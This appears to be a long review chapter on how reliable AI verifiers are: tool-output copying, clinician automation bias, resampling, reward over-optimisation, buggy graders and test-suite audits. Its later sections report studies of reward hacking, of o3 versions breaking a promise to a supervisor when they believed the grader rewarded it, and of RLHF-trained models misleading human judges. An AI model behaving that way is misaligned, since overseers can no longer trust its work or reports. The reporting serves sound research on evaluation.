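Requiring all three verifiers to accept an answer is far more reliable than requiring a majority when their errors are independent, and it loses only about one correct answer in seven. It loses just as many correct answers when the verifiers share errors, but is no more reliable than a majority, because most of the wrong answers that a majority accepts are accepted by all three.

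The strict rule also suits verifiers that accept most correct answers. Some of the layout tasks had programs that accepted, on average, fewer than a third of the good layouts. If three such programs erred independently, fewer than 4% of the good layouts would pass all three. Weighted voting is a better choice for these tasks because it can give less weight to programs that reject too many good layouts.

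The best way to combine verdicts also depends on what each verifier checks. If several judges all estimate whether an answer is correct, their verdicts are noisy measurements of the same thing, and voting or averaging cancels some of the noise. If each verifier checks a different requirement, a single failure can make the answer wrong. For example, a formal translation of a theorem must both pass the proof checker and mean the same as the original. Averaging the two verdicts would give half credit to a well-formed statement of the wrong theorem, so the translation should have to pass both checks.

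## Experiments in which the verifier is made wrong

The methods in the previous section work best when each verdict is a separate piece of evidence. But a model that sees a verifier's answer before giving its own may copy it. To test for copying, researchers replace the verifier's answer with a false one, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the model's agreement adds little or no evidence beyond the verifier's answer.

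### How copying weakens agreement

In the earlier example, a verifier is right on 80% of four-option questions and a model on 70%, with independent errors. In a variant of this example, the model copies the verifier on some questions and answers the rest on its own.

| Share of answers copied | Model matches the verifier when it is right | Model matches the verifier when it is wrong | Matching answers that are correct |
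|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 85% | 55% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% | 91% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Copying the verifier's answer makes agreement more common and less informative. If the model always copies, the two answers always match, and a matching answer is no more likely to be correct than the verifier's answer alone.

An experiment with false answers measures the third column directly. A match multiplies the odds that the verifier is right by the second column divided by the third. This ratio is 7 without copying, about 1.5 when the model copies half the time, and 1 when it always copies.

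### False results from search, summaries and code

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran this kind of experiment on 14 models with three tools:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- **A sub-agent.** The models requested summaries of papers and novels from a second model, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. The summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, described a design based on convolution instead of attention.
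- **A code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided each output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign half the time.

The adoption rate is how often a model's final answer contains the false result. A model should usually trust a search engine over its memory for facts it doesn't know, so a high rate is not always a fault. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the rate on just the items that each model had answered correctly without the tool.

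| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | False results adopted | Adopted where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 55% | 68% | 56% |
| Sub-agent | 29% | 40% | 27% |
| Code executor | 85% | 36% | 34% |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a search tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the false search results. GPT-5.4-nano solved 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided but adopted the false output on 60% of those it could solve. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted the false output on only 5% of the problems it could solve, but like other models it abandoned correct answers after reading false search results, in its case 59% of them.

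Models adopted absurd search results less often. When the results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models repeated it 13% of the time. When a number was wrong by more than a factor of two, they adopted it 25% of the time.

Six models adopted 40% of the false outputs when they came from the code executor, but only 2% when the user supplied the same outputs. For search results and summaries, it made little difference whether they came from a tool or the user.

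In a smaller test with 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without search, they adopted 33% to 40%. The experiment was harsher than ordinary search in that the researchers removed the true answer from every result, so a model that searched again found no contrary evidence.

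Some models passed on a false result even though their reasoning pointed to a problem with it. Full reasoning was available for two Qwen3 models. In the arithmetic runs that ended with a false number, the reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time for one model and 96% for the other, and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. The final answers warned the user in 0 of 355 runs and 12 of 173. The conflict counts include remarks about rounding or formatting, so they may overstate how often the reasoning cast doubt on the result, but the correct-value counts are not affected. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning. Someone who saw only the final answers would have counted these runs as agreement.

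Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce adoption by changing the instructions for six of the models. One prompt told them to use tools again to verify any result that conflicted with what they knew. Adoption fell from 75% to 70% for search, from 39% to 35% for the sub-agent and from 40% to 30% for code, and accuracy did not fall when the tools were right. Another prompt told the models to compare results with their own knowledge. It lowered adoption further for search (to 68%) and the sub-agent (to 29%), but it also reduced accuracy by three to four percentage points when these tools were right.

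These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly an agent's agreement with its tool supports an answer. With the ordinary prompt, the six models answered correctly 94% of the time when the search results were right and repeated the false answer 75% of the time when the results were wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by only about 1.25. If search results were right 80% of the time, agreement would raise confidence in the answer from 80% to 83%, or to 84% with the verification prompt. Agreement with the code executor is stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by about 2.5, or by 3.3 with the verification prompt.

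Images provide a stricter test because they give the model evidence that contradicts the tool. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a model photographs of objects with a false report that a detector had not found them. On average, the model gave a 14% probability that the object was visible, compared with 99% when the report was true. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised this average only to 46%.

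### Whether stronger models defer more

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the larger model in a family usually adopted fewer false results. Gemma-4-31B, for example, adopted 23% of the sub-agent's false claims, while Gemma-4-12B adopted 61%. There were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which adopted slightly more false code outputs than GPT-OSS-20B (58% compared with 55%).

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite trend. Their agents, which ran on Qwen2.5 models, sorted research papers into 40 subject categories with the help of a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the links between items (here, citations between papers). The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could hardly use the network. Agreement with the network rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

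Wang and Vemuri did not alter the network's output, but it was right on only about 48% of the papers in the test. The largest agent agreed with the network 98% of the time, so it must have repeated at least 96% of the network's errors. The network also provided a score that flagged predictions likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent called the tool only once and never looked at the score.

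This deference made the 7-billion-parameter agent less accurate on papers whose neighbours in the citation graph mostly shared their category. It was right 71% of the time when it used the network, compared with 81% when it could look up the neighbours' categories instead. However, the agent would have done worse with no tool. Its unaided accuracy was between 16% and 42%, depending on the group of papers, and the network's was between 30% and 71%. Wang and Vemuri tried a simple rule for deciding when to ignore the network. The rule improved accuracy on one group of papers and reduced it on the other two, with no overall gain.

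The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Wang and Vemuri's largest model was smaller than any of the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, and part of the rise in agreement is probably due to larger models being more able to use the tool at all. Wang and Vemuri also counted agreement with both right and wrong outputs, while Yang and colleagues counted only the adoption of false ones. The models' knowledge differed too, and a model needs some knowledge of the task to reject a tool's false output. The Qwen2.5 models could rarely classify the papers unaided, whereas Yang and colleagues' models could solve most of the arithmetic problems. Deference may therefore rise as models learn to use tools and fall as they learn enough to recognize false outputs, but neither study tested this directly.

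### Misleading feedback compared with none

Wang and Vemuri's agent did better with a network that made many mistakes than with no tool, but a tool that is nearly always wrong could be worse than none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by giving agents accurate results, misleading results or no results, with the same prompt and the same actions each time. The agents answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages, judged whether evidence supports the claims in FEVER, and solved GSM8K arithmetic problems with a calculator. The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are accuracies.

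| Task | Model | Accurate results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading search results were much worse than no results in every test. Copying caused only some of the harm. When its results were misleading, GPT-4o used nearly all of its eight permitted steps on average, which suggests that it often kept searching without finding an answer.

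Persistent errors caused most of the harm. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were accurate, Qwen2.5-7B's HotpotQA score recovered to 39.1. GPT-4o was much less affected than Qwen2.5-7B by a single false result at the start, but it still failed when the false results continued. This qualifies the findings on model strength, since a stronger model may catch an isolated error and still follow a tool that is wrong every time.

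Rejecting bad results helps only if the model has a better source for its answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a filter that repeated each query and accepted a result only if the answers were consistent. When most results were misleading, the filter rejected nearly all of the misleading ones with Qwen2.5-7B, but performance improved only slightly because the model then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. The filter worsened the performance of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 2.9 on HotpotQA without any results.

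### A false premise given to both sides

A verifier can repeat a model's mistake without seeing the model's answer if both start from the same false information. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming tasks by adding a false sentence to each task description, such as a claim that the input list is sorted. The hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct stayed the same. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, a model given the same description wrote its own tests, and the system chose the program that passed the most of these tests.

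Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the false sentence lowered the share of tasks with a correct final program by 8.4 percentage points. Part of the drop came from worse programs, but the system also became worse at choosing among them. The share of tasks on which it chose a wrong program when a correct one was available rose by 4.3 points.

The tests missed the same cases as the programs. Normally, 41% of the tests with list inputs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote for one benchmark used an unsorted list. This fell to 22% when the description claimed that lists were sorted, but was 42% when the description included an irrelevant true sentence instead. In one task, the system chose a program that found the first even number in a list and treated all the later numbers as even too. None of the generated tests included a list that would have exposed the mistake.

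He, Wang and colleagues then kept the same programs and removed the false sentence only from the test writer's instructions. The rate of choosing a wrong program over an available correct one fell by 2.9 percentage points when Qwen-7B wrote the tests, by 4.3 with GPT-4o-mini and by 7.9 with Qwen-32B. The benchmark has 164 tasks, so the largest drop is at most 13 tasks.

Adding tests hardly helped when the test writer treated the false sentence as true. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the rate unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by 2.6 points on another. In a separate comparison of remedies, extra tests raised the share of correct final programs from 77.0% to 78.0%, while a reviewer that checked each program's robustness without relying on the false sentence raised it to 81.8%.

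These experiments used small or older models, and outside an experiment nobody knows which sentence is false. A user can still apply the finding by giving the test writer the original requirements instead of the solver's summary of them. If the original requirements are wrong, this won't help, and the user needs other evidence, such as examples of the program's intended behaviour.

### Clinicians who saw a wrong suggestion

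People who check an AI's answer can be swayed by it in much the same way. In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy sharply even among very experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and the 12 wrong ones were among the next 40. Radiologists with moderate experience rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong.

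*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether training prevents automation bias. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

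Physicians who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some altered suggestions scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors harmed performance only on the three altered cases, scores on those were about 28 points lower. Because the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, the difference includes the help that the control group received and does not show how much worse physicians would do with wrong advice than with none.

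In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants interpreted images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used the same approach with medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert's first estimate and the AI's advice fell on opposite sides of a 25% threshold and the expert switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected an error 29 times and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times, or in 7% of all assessments.

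A large trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm. An AI's errors misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), mainly because the AI was wrong in just 120 of them. The 10% rate among those 120 is a better measure of how reliably pathologists would catch an error.

Showing reviewers a second, independent assessment can reduce the harm. In a later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each suggestion, averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval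 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may work less well in practice, because the rating models are more likely to share ChatGPT's natural errors than errors the researchers inserted.

### Recording answers before the comparison

The simplest protection against copying is to record the model's answer before giving the model the verifier's answer, and to hide the model's answer from the verifier, whether a person or a model. This precaution also matters when interpreting physician review of an AI system in Utah, which a later section covers.

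In the published version of their trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues measured how much GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis depended on seeing the clinician's diagnoses. They compared 29 cases in which the model had seen the clinician's answers with 29 matched cases in which it had not. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. Seeing the clinician's answers therefore probably caused nearly all of the complete agreement in the first group.

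Liu and colleagues asked a vision model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The answer went from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong after 9.9%. Its correctness did not change after the other 78.3%. In a sample of cases where the model began with the right answer and the tool was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer 13.9% of the time. This figure is approximate because another model judged whether the tools were right, and its judgments varied between runs.

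Answering first can lead to worse answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who answered first and then revised. The difference in total scores was smaller (85% against 82%) and could have been due to chance. A model's accuracy may drop much more if it has to answer without its tools. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer to 15% of the HotpotQA questions without search results, compared with 34% with accurate search results.

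The user can avoid most of this drawback by keeping both answers. The first answer shows whether the model agrees with the verifier independently. The revised answer, which can draw on the tool, is often the better one to act on. In the same trial, clinicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after revising. But a match between the revised answer and the tool's is not a second piece of evidence.

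Even a poor first answer can help confirm the verifier's. In an example from the section on theory, a match with a model that was right only 10% of the time raised confidence in the verifier's answer from 80% to 98%, because the two rarely gave the same wrong answer. A mismatch would lower confidence only to about 78%. But such a model can confirm only 10% of the verifier's correct answers.

If the model can't answer without a tool, as with a question about recent events, it and the verifier can use different sources. For example, the model might search news reports while the verifier checks an official database. Neither should see the other's answer before recording its own, and the user should check that the news reports did not take their figures from the same database.

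## Experiments on selecting and training for a verifier's approval

A verifier's approval can lose value when it decides which answers reach the user, even if the model never sees the verifier's answer. A system may draw answers from a model until one passes, or a developer may train the model to produce answers that pass. Both methods remove the wrong answers that the verifier catches and keep those that it misses.

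### Sampling until an answer passes

Suppose a model tries a question again whenever the verifier rejects its answer, and neither the model's chance of answering correctly nor the verifier's error rates change between attempts. The probability that the first accepted answer is correct then equals the verifier's positive predictive value on that question. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes without making the passing answer more likely to be correct.

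If the model cannot solve the question at all, *p* and the positive predictive value are both 0. A verifier that accepts 1% of the model's wrong answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

Across many questions, the accepted answers become less reliable as the limit on attempts rises, because the questions that remain unanswered are mostly hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give a simple model of this, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The table shows what these values imply.

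| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 76% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 72% |

Programs that pass on the first attempt are correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for those that pass on the second and 42% for those that pass on the third. Knowing how many answers were rejected before one was accepted therefore helps a user judge whether the accepted answer is correct.

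The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the good a correct one does. If the two are equal, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the good, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the good, it is better not to use the model at all.

### Resampling a weak model to match a strong one

Stroebl and colleagues wanted to know whether a cheap model given many attempts could replace a better model given one attempt. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, a similar benchmark. They used the benchmarks' own tests as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same tasks as the reference standard.

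Weaker models produced more false acceptances. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, the share that also passed the larger suite rose almost linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. This share limits the accuracy that resampling can reach. If 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, the model can't match one that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, however many programs it writes. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. Most of the difference came from tasks with poor tests.

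The best number of attempts was also low when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one. It was five or fewer for all four Llama models in that part of the study. With lower penalties, some weak models gained from many more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

These models are now several generations old, and later work affects how to interpret their results in three ways. First, the larger test suites also have faults. In a 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi review, MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these accepted programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues had removed 28 tasks on which the larger suite rejected every program, but that filter would miss subtler faults, so they may have overstated the gap.

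The disadvantage of weaker models may also be specific to fixed tests. The trend can reverse when the verifier is a model. The verifier described earlier caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Fixed tests may pass a weak model's faulty program because none of them covers the fault, whereas a model verifier may accept a strong model's wrong answer because it is plausible. The same model verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter, so it helps least on the hard questions that need the most attempts.

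Theoretical work that Gupta and Joshi cite shows that the ceiling on resampling's accuracy depends on how the verifier behaves when it accepts almost no wrong answers. False rejections only add attempts, so a very strict verifier can be the better choice. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a positive predictive value of 33% and accepts an answer after about seven attempts on average. One that accepts only 5% of correct answers but 0.05% of wrong ones has a positive predictive value of 84% and takes about 340 attempts. Tests with few samples can't show whether a verifier is that good at its strictest setting.

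### Over-optimising a learned reward

Reinforcement learning, unlike sampling, changes the model. The model writes answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If some wrong answers score well, they become more common too, so the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts can rise during training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large model scored higher, then optimised a language model's answers for the small models' scores, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n*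 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers.

The large model's score, which stood for the truth, rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, the curve was:

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's original ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces that improvement. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on a run with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d* fitted best.

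Noise in the verifier's scores is part of the cause. If an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, the highest-scoring answers will tend to be those whose errors raised their scores. When quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. But this noise alone would only slow the improvement. For true quality to fall, the errors must be larger or more one-sided among the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

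Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score and reduced the decline after it. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better trade-off, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the theory so that the point where the true score starts to fall depends on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from.

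### Automatic graders with bugs

Automatic graders, such as answer checkers and test suites, can have bugs that let wrong answers pass. Developers now often train models with them, partly because they seem harder to exploit than a learned reward. For *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty graders for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs, along with a strict version of each. The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none of these.

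Ray designed the wrong answers to probe the bugs, so these rates would be much lower on ordinary mistakes. The rates are more relevant to a model under training, which can concentrate on whatever earns a reward. When a simple search kept and varied the arithmetic answers that the faulty grader rewarded, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct. With the strict grader, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct. The search found the bugs easily, but it chose among a small set of prepared answers and used no language model, so it doesn't show how often a real model would find them.

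Ray also tested an existing open-source checker for mathematics. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers because its rules for what counts as a final answer were looser than Ray's. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could read fewer answer formats.

### Errors that a model can and cannot learn

Training on imperfect graders has nevertheless produced large gains. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP tasks with the benchmark's own tests as the reward. On 90 other tasks, the average share of tests its programs passed rose from 49% to about 89%. GLM4 9B's average rose from 61% to 88%.

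They then deliberately corrupted the reward. In the main experiment, the model wrote a group of programs for each task, and the grader reversed every test result for a fixed share of the groups. Reversing 20% of groups lowered Qwen3's final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though both differences were smaller than the uncertainty. Reversing 40% lowered the score sharply.

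The training method explains this tolerance, because it compares each answer with the average of its group and reinforces those that score above it. If the verifier's errors are random, correct answers earn an average reward of *s* and wrong ones an average of *f*. Correct answers therefore earn more on average as long as *s* − *f*, known as Youden's *J*, is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model improves when *J* is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. In its programming experiments with artificial noise, the change from improvement to decline came at zero. Reversing the rewards in 20% of groups shrinks the average training update to 60% of its size but doesn't change its direction.

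This reasoning fails if the grader's errors favour something the model can learn to produce. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the accepted wrong answers all have some feature the model can add at will. An answer with this feature always earns the reward, while a correct answer without it earns the reward only 95% of the time. Training will then favour the feature, even though *J* is 0.85.

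*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such errors in simple arithmetic tasks. Learning slowed, stalled or collapsed depending on the pattern of errors, and neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted which would happen. Gupta and Joshi found the same division across the studies they reviewed. The table combines their figures with those of Plesner and colleagues.

| Kind of grader error | Usual effect | Example |
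|---|---|---|
| Random | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score | Reversing 30% of groups cost Qwen3 8B about 2 points |
| Systematic, but the model does not exploit it | Little harm | Weak MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed |
| Answer key repeats the model's own mistakes | Steady loss | Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100% |
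| Systematic, and the model can produce what triggers it | Learning stalls or collapses | Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 86% with a correct grader |

Whether a model learns to exploit a verifier's error depends partly on how often it triggers the error by accident at the start of training, because training can reinforce only what the model already produces. It also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. In the arithmetic tests, models did not learn to exploit an error that the verifier made on only half of the outputs that could trigger it.

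The evidence for tolerance has limits. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a task came up, so their artificial errors did not persist the way a real grader's blind spots do. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90% for the real tests. They ran each judge only once. The structure of random noise also matters, since reversing 10% of individual test results lowered Qwen3's score by about five points, more than reversing 30% of whole groups did.

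Some gains may also have little to do with the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete the text of 55% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so an improvement under heavy noise doesn't always show that the grader was informative.

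### Models that side with their grader

A model might learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards, instead of exploiting one particular bug. As long as the grader is right, such a model behaves the same as one that tries to do the task properly. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader.

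The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of a version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insisted on honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

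The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average, whether the documents described its preferences as conflicting with those of users, company leaders or European law. There was little change when the conflict was between two of these others, so the trend was specific to the grader. The trend was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

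The results cover one training run of a model that is now old, and fine-tuning on false documents may have side effects that the researchers did not detect. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading. A model can be aware of a grader without siding with it, but if it does side with the grader, the grader's approval is weakest as evidence on the questions where the grader is known to be wrong.

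### Training on human approval

Human judges can also become less reliable as models train for their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of answers that models gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

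The rewards imitated human approval. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

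| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, but human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' answers, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

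If half of the answers are correct and evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall from 63% to 53% with the general reward, so the evaluators' approval would be almost no evidence of correctness.

A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable from the text the model received, according to a check by GPT-4o. The reward models received none of the text, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check whether it was true. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

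Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full text to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the text again and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown that people would catch the improved model's remaining errors.

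In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen's team said that many training systems shorten texts and that hiding the text from the reward model imitated human judges who lack the time to read it. The original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice. Its figures are therefore best read as evidence about judges who cannot check the facts. Training for such a judge's approval makes answers more persuasive, but it can make them more accurate if the judge has the facts.

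### Keeping a separate check

One remedy for over-selection is to check the chosen answers with a second verifier that played no part in choosing them. On the hard tasks in the HumanEval example, 37% of accepted programs are correct. If these programs also had to pass a second set of tests, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors, 71% of those that passed would be correct. A second set that missed the same faults as the first would not raise the share above 37%.

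Training may need the separate check frequently. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, learning stalled with the faulty grader but progressed slowly when a correct one replaced it at every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required a correct grader at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty grader rewarded.

Repairing the grader also helps, but perhaps only against known faults. One group retrained a model judge on the inputs that had fooled it, which cut its average number of false acceptances in later training runs from 655 to 42. A new search still found inputs that the retrained versions wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

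A verifier's error rate measured before training soon goes out of date because the model's answers change. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge credited the model with meeting more criteria as training went on. The share of this new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false acceptances and false rejections on the model's answers at the start and end of training.

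## Audits of code that passed its tests

A test suite verifies a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones, so it checks only a sample of what the program does. Auditors who rechecked test results with expert reviewers or stricter tests found that many wrong programs had passed and many correct ones had failed.

### What a test suite checks

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and its function returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. But it is wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year because years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

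The function is wrong for only three years in every 400. Adding a test for 1900 would expose the fault, but adding tests for 100 randomly chosen years would still leave a 47% chance of missing it.

Tests can also give wrong results when the task description is incomplete. If the task does not mention negative years, the tests may not cover them, so a function that crashes on one could pass. If the tests call the function `is_leap` but the task never gave that name, a correct function with any other name will fail.

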